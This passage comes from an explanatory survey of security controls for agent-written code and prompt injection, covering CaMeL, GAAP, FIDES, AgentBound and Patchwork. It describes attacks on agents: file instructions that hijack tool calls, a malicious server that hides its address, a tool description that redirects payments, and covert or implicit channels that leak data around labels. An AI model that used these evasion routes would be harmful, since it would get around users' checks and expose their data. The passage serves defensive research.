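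Zhao and colleagues ran about 400 small tests that combined sound or faulty code with a surrounding program, and the compiler handled all of them correctly. They then compared LACUNA with an agent that called the same tools in the usual way, using 392 simulated customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench.

| Model | Tasks solved with ordinary tool calls | Tasks solved with LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
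| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

With DeepSeek, LACUNA scored 14 percentage points below the ordinary agent, a difference of about 55 tasks, though the paper describes the result as "on par". Anyone who adopts LACUNA in its present form for its checks should expect a somewhat less capable agent, at least with models like these.

The compiler's rejection rate depended heavily on the model and the task. On a set of difficult research questions, it rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's code, and the average question needed 0.7 retries. In τ²-bench's retail conversations, it rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code. For the weaker Gemini model, the rate ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecom support, where most turns made no progress. Zhao and colleagues suspect the difficulty is partly due to models being trained on less Scala than Python.

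They also tested LACUNA with prompt injections from AgentDojo. Of 949 attacks on each model, seven succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with OpenAI's o4-mini. TACIT, an earlier system from the same group, allowed none with Gemini and one with o4-mini. These rates are low, but the comparison didn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks the models would have resisted anyway. The compiler can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task needs.

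### Asking again only when the effects grow

Once a machine can list a program's effects, it can also help decide which changes need a new approval. Chrome already asks again when an extension's declared permissions grow, but here the comparison would use what the code can do, not what its developer declares. Let *A* be the set of effects the user has approved, and *E*(*P′*) the set that an analysis finds in the new version *P′*. The system accepts the new version automatically if

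*E*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*,

that is, if the user has already approved everything the new version can do. Otherwise it asks about *E*(*P′*) \ *A*, the effects that are new.

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) build a general model of permissions on this kind of test. Each tool has a signed "effect contract" that lists everything a call to it can do. The system compares the contract with the user's approval before every call and whenever the contract changes. A tool that begins forwarding data to another company therefore needs fresh approval even if its name and inputs stay the same. If the system has no contract for a call, the call doesn't run. Wei and Xiong prove several properties of the model but haven't measured it in use.

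In the expense example, the user has approved reading the receipts folder and contacting the currency server. An agent then proposes these versions:

| New version | Effects the analysis finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds amounts differently | Read receipts, contact the currency server | Accept |
| Uses a built-in table of exchange rates | Read receipts | Accept |
| Saves a summary in the receipts folder | Read receipts, contact the currency server, write to the folder | Ask about writing |
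| Sends error reports to its developer | Read receipts, contact the currency server, contact the developer's server | Ask about the developer's server |
| Takes the server's address from a settings file | Read receipts, contact any server | Ask about other servers |
| Sends whole receipts to the currency server | Read receipts, contact the currency server | Accept |

With hash pinning, the user would have seen a prompt for all six versions. With effect comparison, the user sees prompts for three, each about something specific the user can consider. But the version that sends whole receipts passes without a prompt, because its effects are exactly the ones the user approved.

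A finer description of effects would catch it. Wei and Xiong treat disclosing information as a separate effect, defined by the information and its recipient. In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a quarterly expense summary and send it to a manager. The approval covers reading the receipts and disclosing the summary to the manager. Uploading the receipts to an outside analysis service would need further approval. Similarly, the expense program's approval would cover sending a date and a currency code to the currency server, but sending a whole receipt would be a new effect.

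Something would then have to work out what each request contains, and the Brown system's synopsis is too coarse for this. The file-writing tool sends only the length of the text, but its synopsis would look the same if the tool sent the text itself. The original expense program also sends information taken from a receipt, so both versions would have the same entry in their synopses. Telling the two versions apart requires tracking data inside permitted effects.

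The system also needs a rule for versions that drop an effect, such as the one with built-in exchange rates. If *A* stays the same, a later version can contact the currency server again without new approval, just as a Chrome extension can restore a permission it once had. Removing the unused effect from *A* is safer and adds at most one approval request.

Most of these questions do not arise if the tools an agent writes can never have more access than the agent itself. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at Amazon. Its agents write new tools in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A tool's type lists the permissions it requests, and the system accepts the tool only if those permissions are within the agent's own, so nobody has to approve each tool separately. This approach could work for the scripts in OpenClaw's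 learned skills, but not for a skill's written instructions, which have no type for a compiler to check.

Nobody has yet counted how often an effect comparison would require user approval, but a study of MCP by Ameur and colleagues provides a hint. About 40% of the new approvals that exact pinning would have required were for changes to a description or title alone. An effect comparison would skip these if the code's effects stayed the same. It would also skip harmful new descriptions, so a client would need another check for those.

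### False alarms and hidden effects

Because a static analysis allows for every possible run, it often lists effects that never occur. The version of the expense program that reads the server's address from a settings file may only ever contact the currency server. The file's contents can't be determined in advance, so the analysis reports that the program may contact any server, and the user gets a false alarm. Frequent false alarms would add to the prompts that users already approve without much thought.

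False alarms matter less when the code's author has to deal with them. LACUNA returns a rejection to the model, which can rewrite the code in a form the compiler accepts. The user waits a few extra seconds and doesn't have to decide anything. The Brown system reports a rejected tool to its developer, who can add the missing sandbox. A strict check therefore causes much less trouble while the code is being written than after an update has reached thousands of users.

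An effect that the analysis misses is more dangerous than a false alarm. The Brown prototype analyses Rust, whose strict rules make effects fairly easy to find. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where a running program can choose a function by name or build text and run it as code. Adam and colleagues expect an analysis of these languages to be harder to make reliable and to reject more harmless calls. Their analysis also doesn't cover shell commands, databases or web services. Even limiting which websites a tool can contact is a crude control, because the same site may let an agent both read and publish posts.

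Scala has similar gaps. A program can use *reflection* to look up functions by name at run time, which avoids the compiler's checks. It can also start a separate program that the compiler does not check. Zhao and colleagues recommend a "safe mode" that forbids both, and write that without it, generated code needs the same caution as any other untrusted code.

Run-time limits can catch some of what analysis misses. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, describe a malicious MCP server that claims to look up places on Google Maps. While running, it assembles the address of a different server from numbers, so a search of the code for suspicious addresses would find nothing. AgentBound runs each MCP server in a container whose firewall allows only approved addresses, which blocked the connection to that server.

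### Who writes the policy

All these checks compare code with a policy that somebody has to write. The Brown researchers assume that a suitable policy exists and suggest that a language model might produce one for each request. LACUNA depends on developers giving each gap only the capabilities it needs. In a review of the field, Rashidi finds that every enforcement mechanism covered relies on an honest policy author and that none deals with mistakes in the policy.

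AgentBound has language models draft the policy for an MCP server. One model reads the server's source code and documentation five times, each time listing the permissions the server needs. A stronger model combines the five lists into a *manifest*, like the one in a browser extension. When the server runs, the user still has to choose which folders and addresses it can access. Bühler and colleagues produced manifests this way for 296 popular servers.

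The researchers sent 96 of the generated manifests to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted theirs as correct, four rejected them, four were still discussing them, and the other 71 didn't reply. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% therefore comes from 21 verdicts. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 96.5% of individual permissions, but high agreement is easy to reach because most servers don't need most permissions. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from doing part of its job but wouldn't expose the user's data.

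Even a correct manifest may not restrict much. Among the 296 servers, 83.1% needed the network and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. The expense program needs the same two permissions. AgentBound also failed to stop a time-of-day server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The agent sent the payments through another tool it was allowed to use, and the time server never exceeded its own permissions.

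Permissions derived from code describe what a program does, whether or not it should. The manifest that stopped the false Google Maps server came from the harmless original. If the models had drafted it from the malicious version, they might well have listed the extra connection as a requirement. A derived manifest is therefore useful as a draft for a person to review and as a baseline for judging later versions. A system that replaced the manifest after every update without comparing it with the old one would approve each change automatically.

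## CaMeL and GAAP: tracking user data through generated code

Telling the two versions of the expense program apart requires following each piece of data through the program and checking where it ends up, because comparing their effects can't distinguish them. Two recent systems do this for code that an AI model has just written. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google introduced GAAP in 2026.

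### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Ordinary access control can limit the service to the data the customer provides, but the service can still do its job badly or pass that data to the service's owner. The customer can use wrong results to claim compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

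Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. The service can use storage, for example by writing the data to a file that its owner collects later. It can use a legitimate channel, for example by hiding data in the details of the bill for its work, which its owner has to receive. Or it can use a *covert channel*, something that nobody intended to carry information. For instance, it can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use to signal to another program that watches for slowdowns on the computer.

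The expense program's request to the currency server is a legitimate channel, and the user can't close it without losing the exchange rates. Lampson proposes letting the customer determine what goes into such channels. If the format of a service's bill is suitably restricted, the bill can carry only a few bits or a few tens of bits of hidden information. Lampson also requires any program the service calls to be either trusted or confined. The user can't confine a server that belongs to another company, so any control has to be applied before the data leaves.

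Information flow control directly addresses this problem. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control and encryption don't. When a program computes a new value, the system labels it by combining the labels of its inputs, and it checks a value's label before letting the value leave. A label can record who may read a value, which protects secrets, and whether an outsider could have written it, which helps against prompt injection. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places CaMeL in this tradition, which it traces to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work.

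### Noninterference and a one-bit leak

The strictest goal in this field is *noninterference*, which means that changing the secrets a program reads must not change anything an outsider can observe. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, traces the definition to a 1976 idea called strong dependency.

Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be two possible starting states of a computer, and write *s*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *s*<sub>2</sub> if they agree on every public value, whatever their secrets. Let *P*(*s*) be the state that program *P* leaves behind when it starts from *s*. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all such pairs,

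*s*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *s*<sub>2</sub> ⟹ *P*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *P*(*s*<sub>2</sub>).

In the expense example, the receipts are secret, and whatever reaches the currency server is public. If the server would receive identical messages for two users with different receipts, those messages reveal nothing about the receipts.

This definition also covers leaks in which the program never copies a secret. In the following program, `total` is secret and `flag` is public:

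```python
if total > 100:
    flag = 1
else:
    flag = 0
```

Anyone who reads `flag` learns whether the total is above 100, which is one bit of information, even though no line copies `total` into `flag`. Under the formula, this is a leak, because two starting states with totals of 80 and 120 can agree on everything public yet end with different flags. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* calls this an *implicit flow*, and a direct copy an *explicit flow*. A program can reveal more by repeating the test with other thresholds. If each test halves the remaining range, ten tests are enough to identify a whole number between 0 and 1,023.

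A labelling system can catch implicit flows by keeping a label for the program's current position as well as for its data. While the program is inside a branch that depends on a secret, every value it sets is labelled secret too.

But full noninterference would forbid a lot of useful software, so a practical system needs exceptions. The lecture slides *Information-flow Security* give two examples of such software. A login page reveals whether a password was right, so its output depends on the stored password, and an encrypted message depends on the text inside it. The original expense program also violates noninterference, because the date and currency code it sends come from a receipt.

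### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL builds on the *dual LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the pattern with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A *privileged model* receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. The model hasn't read the email, so text in the email can't change the plan.
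2. An interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs to make sense of outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined model*, which returns a value of a required type, here an email address. This model can't use any tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records, so Bob's address counts as coming from the email.
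4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a policy. Sending an email might require a recipient the user already trusts. If Bob's address isn't one of those, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message.

The dual LLM pattern consisted of roughly the first two steps, which protect the control flow. The CaMeL paper showed that this wasn't enough. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and his address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. Somebody who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but they can trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. The agent then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to a stranger. Willison, who hadn't noticed this flaw in the pattern, welcomed the last two steps as a fix.

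Because of this separation, CaMeL must complete the plan before it reads anything, so it can't handle a request such as "do what it says in this file", where the file determines the steps. It also can't ensure that the quarantined model does its work well. An email could cause that model to return an empty summary without breaking any rule about where data may go.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

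The CaMeL paper says, in a passage Willison quotes, that its approach "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later experiments with newer models show the drawbacks of this protection.

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), who introduced GAAP in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, ran the AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 and no attacks. An unprotected agent completed 80.1% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 71.0% when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times, and 64.6% with a single attempt. The single-attempt figure is the better guide to real use, because a program that fails halfway may already have sent an email, and the next attempt may send it again.

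Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. Turning the checks on reduced the share of tasks it completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way, because there are only 16 banking tasks, which the researchers ran three times each. But the drop is consistent with another experiment they report, on 21 Slack tasks. In that experiment, a similar system called TypeGuard fell from 15 completed tasks to 8 when its developers turned on the policies, and CaMeL completed 7.

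The checks seem to add little protection. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with the policy off, and in none of the 588 that finished with it on. Separating the two models had already stopped nearly all attacks, but it isn't enough by itself. In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions. The privileged model then wrote a loop that would call whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file could control the agent's actions.

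However, AgentDojo is a poor test of the policy checks. Stanley and colleagues note that its attacks mostly try to make an agent do something wrong, not to extract private data, which tracking who may read each piece of data is meant to prevent. The benchmark also includes tasks that a careful policy should refuse, such as paying whatever amount is listed in an unverified file.

### How GAAP tracks data

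Unlike CaMeL, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) does not rely on the user's request or the privileged model being trustworthy. Stanley and colleagues assume an attacker who sees everything the AI model reads, controls everything it writes and may run some or all of the outside services. This covers both a dishonest AI company and a user who pastes in a harmful prompt. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server came from the user's own prompt, so CaMeL would have treated it as trusted. GAAP would have prompted for permission before sending the credentials file to that server.

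GAAP keeps private data in a database on the user's side and gives the model only the names of the entries, such as "date of birth". The user therefore has to refer to private data without stating it, for example by asking "Given my age, can I vote?" instead of "As a 20-year-old, can I vote?" The program looks up the date of birth when it runs. GAAP doesn't protect anything the user types directly into a request.

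The model then writes a program for the task. Before running it, GAAP uses static analysis to trace every route from a source of private data to a tool call. The sources are entries in the database and the results of earlier tool calls, since a file or an email may contain anything. The analysis identifies which private data each call could disclose. When the program reaches a call, GAAP checks whether the user has already decided if this data may go to this recipient. It runs the call if the user has allowed this and blocks it if the user has refused. If there is no record, GAAP pauses the program and asks the user, for instance, whether the contents of a certain file may go to a certain email address.

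GAAP starts with no permissions and collects them by asking the user. The first time a user asks the agent to check in for a flight, GAAP asks whether it may share the user's date of birth and airline rewards number. The next time, it asks only about new items, such as the confirmation number. The user can also allow a disclosure just once, or withdraw a permission later. Each permission covers a piece of data and a recipient, not a particular program, so it still applies when the agent writes different code the next day.

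GAAP also treats the AI model as a recipient. If a program needs the model to read a file and decide what to do next, GAAP checks whether the company that runs the model may have the file. If so, the model can read it and write a second program, and the labels carry over to that program. Unlike CaMeL, GAAP can therefore follow instructions in a file.

Data can also come back from a service that received it earlier. GAAP keeps a *disclosure log* of everything it has let out, and Stanley and colleagues tested it with a user who had forgotten allowing a file called `secret_info.txt` into a remote database. When the user later asked the agent to email some results from that database, GAAP first prompted the user for permission to share `secret_info.txt` with the recipient. The log covers only disclosures made through GAAP, so it would have missed a file that the user had uploaded by hand.

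By default, GAAP treats a service's output as if it might contain anything the service has ever received. It also can't distinguish between the recipients of different emails, because all emails go through the same tool. *Annotations* supply the missing facts, for example that a food delivery service may return an order but never a password. The researchers wrote annotations for ten MCP servers and hope that volunteers will write and check the rest.

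### Testing GAAP

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks, such as ordering food, scheduling meetings and emailing figures from a file. They combined the tasks with three attacks on a user's private data: instructions to the agent to add the user's Social Security number to every tool call, to put the user's phone number in every email, and to use the Social Security number wherever a task required the phone number. They compared GAAP with an unprotected agent and two defences that rely on AI models. In one, a second model judges each tool call. In the other, Conseca, an isolated model writes a policy for the task.

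| Attack | No protection | Second model as judge | Conseca | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the Social Security number to every call | 75% succeeded | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Add the phone number to every email | 100% | Some succeeded | Some succeeded | 0% |
| Swap the phone number for the Social Security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The third attack shows the advantage of tracking where data comes from. A string of digits in an email looks much like a phone number, and both model-based defences let it through. GAAP relies on the label, which shows which database entry the digits came from, rather than on the digits themselves. However, the attack applied to only a tenth of the tasks, so the last row is based on two tasks.

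The zeros in GAAP's results show that it works as designed, but it is designed only to ensure that disclosures match the user's answers. If a harmful program leads to a question and the user says yes, GAAP allows the data to be sent.

GAAP completed 76.0% of these tasks, compared with 81.0% for the unprotected agent. On AgentDojo it completed 64.6%, the same as CaMeL with one attempt. It took 13% longer than the unprotected agent on average. Its model costs for the whole set of tasks were lower, at $0.52 instead of $0.67, because it didn't resend the full conversation to the model at every step.

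### What each system has to trust

| | CaMeL | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Not trusted |
| The model that writes the program | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Emails, files and web pages | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Tools and outside services | Tools trusted to work as described | Services not trusted, but annotations about them are |
| The rules | A policy that somebody writes in advance | The user's answers |
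| The software that runs the program and checks the labels | Trusted | Trusted |
| What the system protects | The agent's actions and the user's data | The user's data only |

GAAP makes fewer assumptions but also guarantees less. A prompt injection could still make an agent under GAAP delete a folder or book the wrong flight, as long as doing so sent no private data anywhere new. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects the agent's actions.

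Neither system would have stopped the false Postmark server, which added its extra recipient beyond the reach of any label.

### The expense program with labels

A reader label lists everyone who may see a value. FIDES, a system from Microsoft that resembles CaMeL, combines such labels by intersection, according to Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, and a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

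*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

The program may send *z* to a set of recipients *T* only if *T* ⊆ *R*(*z*).

In the expense example, only the user may read the receipts at first. To get an exchange rate, the user needs a *release rule*, an exception that lets the currency server read a date and a currency code.

| Value | Where it comes from | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The receipts folder | User |
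| Amount | The receipt | User |
| Date and currency code | The receipt | User |
| Date and currency code after release | The release rule | User, currency server |
| Exchange rate | The currency server | User, currency server |
| Converted amount | Amount × exchange rate | User |

The original program still works. The readers of the converted amount are {user} ∩ {user, currency server} = {user}, so the program can show it to the user but can't send it back to the server. When the rewritten version tries to send the whole receipt, the system stops the call because the currency server isn't among the receipt's readers. Splitting or encoding the receipt wouldn't get around this check, because the result inherits the receipt's label.

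The release rule has to be outside the code that the agent can rewrite, and it should accept only a real date and a currency code from a fixed list. A dishonest program could still leak a little data by sending a false date and currency that encode part of the receipt. With 365 dates and 150 currencies, one request has 54,750 possible values, so it can carry just under 16 bits, or about two characters of text. Lampson's restricted bill leaks in the same way. A limit of one request per receipt would keep the leak small.

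With CaMeL, someone would have to write the release rule in advance. GAAP has no such rule and would handle this case less well. It labels a file's contents with the file's location, and anything the program extracts carries the same label. In one of the paper's examples, the agent emails only the scores from a file of reviews, but GAAP prompts the user for permission to share the file's contents with the recipient. The original expense program would therefore trigger a prompt about sharing the whole receipt with the currency server. A user who wanted an exchange rate would agree, and that permission would also cover the rewritten version. To avoid this, the user would have to store the date and currency as separate entries in GAAP's database, which would defeat much of the purpose of scanning receipts.

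### Labels that spread too far

Each computation can only keep a label as it is or make it stricter. A summary of a hundred files can be shown only to people allowed to read all hundred, which may leave only the user. Trust labels work the same way. Once an agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards might reflect that email, so a cautious system treats all of it as untrusted.

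Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The figures are the percentages of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Label checks added to the same agent | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES limits the spread of strict labels by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the conversation keeps its old label. This recovered much of the loss in three of the four areas, though FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the agent without checks. The exception was travel, where most tools were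 allowed to run even after the agent had read untrusted text. The labels therefore blocked fewer tool calls, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables outweighed the benefit of hiding data. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks.

A more ambitious approach is to work out which inputs influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) defines *label creep* as the labels that a cautious system attaches from inputs that didn't flow into the result. On AgentDojo, its method removed more label creep than six of the seven alternatives by a clear margin, and it kept the correct labels in almost all the attack cases. This approach can miss a label because an estimate of what influenced a model can be wrong, whereas combining all the labels never misses one.

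### Deliberate exceptions

Every practical system relaxes the labels on some data. *Declassification* relabels a secret so that more people may read it, and *endorsement* relabels untrusted data as trusted. The release rule for dates and currencies is an example of declassification.

FIDES can make exceptions based on how much information a value can hold. If the quarantined model reads an untrusted email and can answer only yes or no, the email can pass at most one bit of information to the agent. A policy may reasonably allow that but not a free-form sentence, which could contain new instructions.

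Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody looking at a particular run can tell an intended exception from a leak that looks the same. In LLMbda, their programming language for agents, each endorsement is a visible instruction in the code. They give a computer-checked proof that endorsing untrusted data can't release secrets as a side effect. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that write and run more code.

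An endorsement can still be a mistake. Their agent, Randori, resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. In both failures, the user asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the agent endorsed the file after an attacker had replaced its contents. Removing the agent's ability to endorse stopped the attack but also prevented some legitimate work. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5%. CaMeL's designers don't intend their system to stop this kind of attack. That seems fair, since the user did ask the agent to obey the file, and no label can show whether a payment request is genuine.

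Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026) decided against declassification in Prudentia, an agent they built on FIDES. Whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to ask the user about each call. For example, a date from a receipt may go to a currency server but perhaps not to an advertiser.

### Branches, timing and other hidden channels

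CaMeL tracks implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. First, CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter when a program changes the variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, but not when the program skips that branch, even though the unchanged value also reveals which way the program went. Second, the loop that lets CaMeL try again after a failure runs outside its label tracking, so whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

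LLMbda closes the first gap by stopping any program that tries to change public state from inside a secret branch. To close the second, Randori tests its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on real data. The language still allows one small leak, because a secret may affect whether a program finishes. Most information flow systems accept this leak.

FIDES deliberately does not track implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in effect ban an agent from making any publicly visible tool call after it had read a secret. FIDES instead enforces *explicit secrecy*, which covers direct copies but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues point out that web browsers make a similar compromise. FIDES also does not cover timing or the size of network messages. GAAP does not prevent an attacker from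 seeing when the user makes requests and in what order.

Lampson recognized in 1973 that closing covert channels takes a lot of computing resources. The operating system could disguise a program's behaviour by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. If the customer can tolerate some leakage, limiting how fast information can escape takes fewer resources. Even with perfect labels, requests to the currency server in the expense example would reveal how many receipts the user processes and on which days.

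These leaks matter much less for accidents than for deliberate attacks. An agent that wrongly guesses that the server is allowed to read receipts will send them openly, and a simple label check will stop it. Hidden channels matter when someone hostile controls the code, as GAAP assumes.

### Questions for the user

GAAP interrupted the user 39 times over 20 tasks, making 55 requests for permission in total. Conseca made about five requests. Stanley and colleagues say the number falls as GAAP stores more answers. When they erased its memory after every task, interruptions rose to 58 and requests to 85. Stored answers help only when the same data goes to the same recipients again. Each new receipt would be a new file, so the expense program's user could expect a new question every time.

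CaMeL has a similar problem. Its designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain policies, and that asking them too many questions wears them down. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Prudentia reduces the number of questions in two ways. It gives the planning model the policies so that the model can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. It can also ask the user to endorse a source instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question about the email instead of ten about the jobs. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average total of 19.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks that the agents completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

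Asking one question instead of ten also means that one careless answer approves all ten jobs. Kolluri and colleagues counted the questions but didn't test them on real users. They assumed that users would approve harmless calls and stop harmful ones, although they warn that frequent prompts make people careless.

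## Ink & Switch and software that users reshape over shared data

In most of the earlier cases, someone approved a program for what it did at the time, and later changes were a problem to contain. Ink & Switch, an independent research lab, wants people to change their programs all the time. It calls this goal *malleable software*. The paper of the same name (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an ecosystem in which anyone can adapt their tools to their needs "with minimal friction".

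One of the essay's authors once worked on a team that tracked tasks on index cards taped to a wall. The team kept changing the layout and added a special area for certain cards. It then moved to a web-based tracker so remote colleagues could take part. The tracker could not show the special area, so the team gave up that part of its process.

Existing ways to customise software would have helped only a little. Settings cover only what the developer anticipated, and plug-ins can change only what the application exposes. People can change open-source code freely, but even a skilled programmer may need hours of preparation to move a button. AI models now write code for people who can't, but a model that generates a separate app doesn't help someone adjust the apps they already use.

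Litt and colleagues propose three remedies. Users should need only a little more skill to change a little more of their software, as in a spreadsheet, where people start by filling in cells and may end up writing formulas. Several tools should be able to work on the same data. And groups should build and share their tools, because most people don't want to become programmers and a hospital department needs a single shared intake form.

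### One store of data per app

The second remedy conflicts with the usual protection on phones and in cloud services, where each app keeps its data in a store that other apps can't open. Browsers separate websites in a similar way through the same-origin policy. Litt and colleagues accept that separate stores conveniently address some security and privacy concerns, but they object that the stores split the plan for one holiday between a notes app, a list in a map app and a calendar. A new tool starts with none of this information, so people stay with whichever app already has it, even if another would do part of the job better.

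Files on a desktop computer don't have this problem, because someone can adjust a photograph's lighting in one program and write a note on it in another. But traditional desktop systems also let any program read nearly all of the user's files. Malleable software could bring that danger back with far more programs, many of them written by amateurs or AI models. Isolating each tool again would prevent the data sharing that malleable software depends on. A word counter, for example, is useful only if it can read an essay written in a different tool.

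### What the lab learned from Patchwork

Ink & Switch has built a series of prototypes to try this out. In PushPin, a shared canvas for notes and pictures, each component had its own document and could communicate with the others only by embedding them. This made components easy to understand, but they couldn't share even simple things, such as which item the user was pointing at. New versions of tools also often failed to read old data. The lab's next system, Farm, stored the tools' source code alongside the data so users could edit a tool while it was running, but they then had to work out how to do so without breaking it for everyone else.

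Patchwork, the current system, adds the kind of version control that programmers use. It stores documents and the code that edits them in the same form, using Automerge, a library that synchronises data between devices and merges people's edits. Every document has a history, and users can make a *branch*, a copy that they can edit without affecting the main version and later merge or discard. In one demonstration (Ink & Switch, 2024), an AI model put its suggested edits to a text on a branch, and the writer chose which to accept.

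The lab wrote the 2025 essay in Patchwork. When the draft grew too long, one author had an AI model help write a tool that showed the length of each section. This took a few minutes, and the tool worked immediately on the existing draft. A co-author asked for the tool and received a link to it, as with any other document. Another tool, for assigning requests for feedback, turned out not to be very useful, but it had taken little effort to make and was easy to remove.

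Some problems were less technical. Litt and colleagues found it unclear who should make decisions about a shared tool, and when people should agree on one version instead of keeping their own. Someone who shares a rough tool also needs a way to say they don't promise to maintain it. At the time of the essay, users could branch a tool but couldn't yet run two branches side by side.

These are a small lab's observations about its own product, so they are weak evidence of how a hospital or a family would manage, though they do come from long use. According to Warth, in *A Local-First Task Framework*, the lab uses Patchwork "for pretty much everything", and it presented the first public release in July 2026.

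In some of the newer experiments, people can use a tool almost as soon as it is written. In *chitter chatter*, rabbits describes a video call in which an AI model reads a live transcript, writes the tool that the callers are discussing and pins it where they can try it. The model runs the tool in a frame inside the page, reads its error messages and fixes the errors by itself. To rabbits, it also "feels inhumane" to make anyone read code that a language model wrote. If many users come to feel this way, most of these tools will go uninspected.

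Patchwork's tools can also alter one another. In *Breadboard*, Reed presents a tool that finds every other tool on the screen and shows which document it has open. The user can then switch any of them to a different tool or document. Breadboard doesn't need the other tools' cooperation, because it reads information already public in the page, as a browser extension would. Reed wants this openness because it makes the system's workings visible and easy to change, though a hostile tool on the same page could presumably use it too.

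### Changes from strangers

Litt and colleagues say they haven't solved this. They write that "dangerous things can happen" when untrusted strangers share modifications to software that can reach sensitive data. They list this problem and the question of how developers would earn money among the challenges that the essay mostly leaves out of scope.

If the expense program were a set of Patchwork tools, the receipts and the claim form would be documents, and a small converter would fill in the amounts. A colleague of a colleague might improve the converter to handle hotel taxes and pass on a link. The new version might send whole receipts to the currency server or to its author. A link to a live document could also bring later changes, as editing a tool did in Farm, unless the user stays with one fixed version. As with a browser extension, the user would have to choose between receiving repairs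 automatically and knowing what they had agreed to run.

The lab's work and Komoroske's writing contain three possible answers, which deal with different parts of the danger.

### Undoing a change

Version history works well against damage to data. If the new converter rounds every amount down, the user can find its edits and reverse them. Ink & Switch's 2024 prototype could undo particular edits even after other people had made later ones, which an ordinary undo command can't do. A more careful user could try the converter on a branch of the claim form and compare the two versions before merging. The branch is then a kind of sandbox for the converter's edits, and it suits people who would never read the tool's code but can tell whether the totals look right.

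As with OpenClaw's learned skills, though, undoing a change can't recall receipts that the tool has already sent.

A complete history can make a leak worse. Automerge "never deletes anything", according to Ink & Switch, which makes its comparisons exact. If someone pastes a card number into a document and removes it a minute later, the number stays in the history, and anyone who later receives the document with its full history could presumably recover it. The same would apply if a converter copied a private receipt into the shared claim form, even if the user reversed the edit the same day.

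### Access one document at a time

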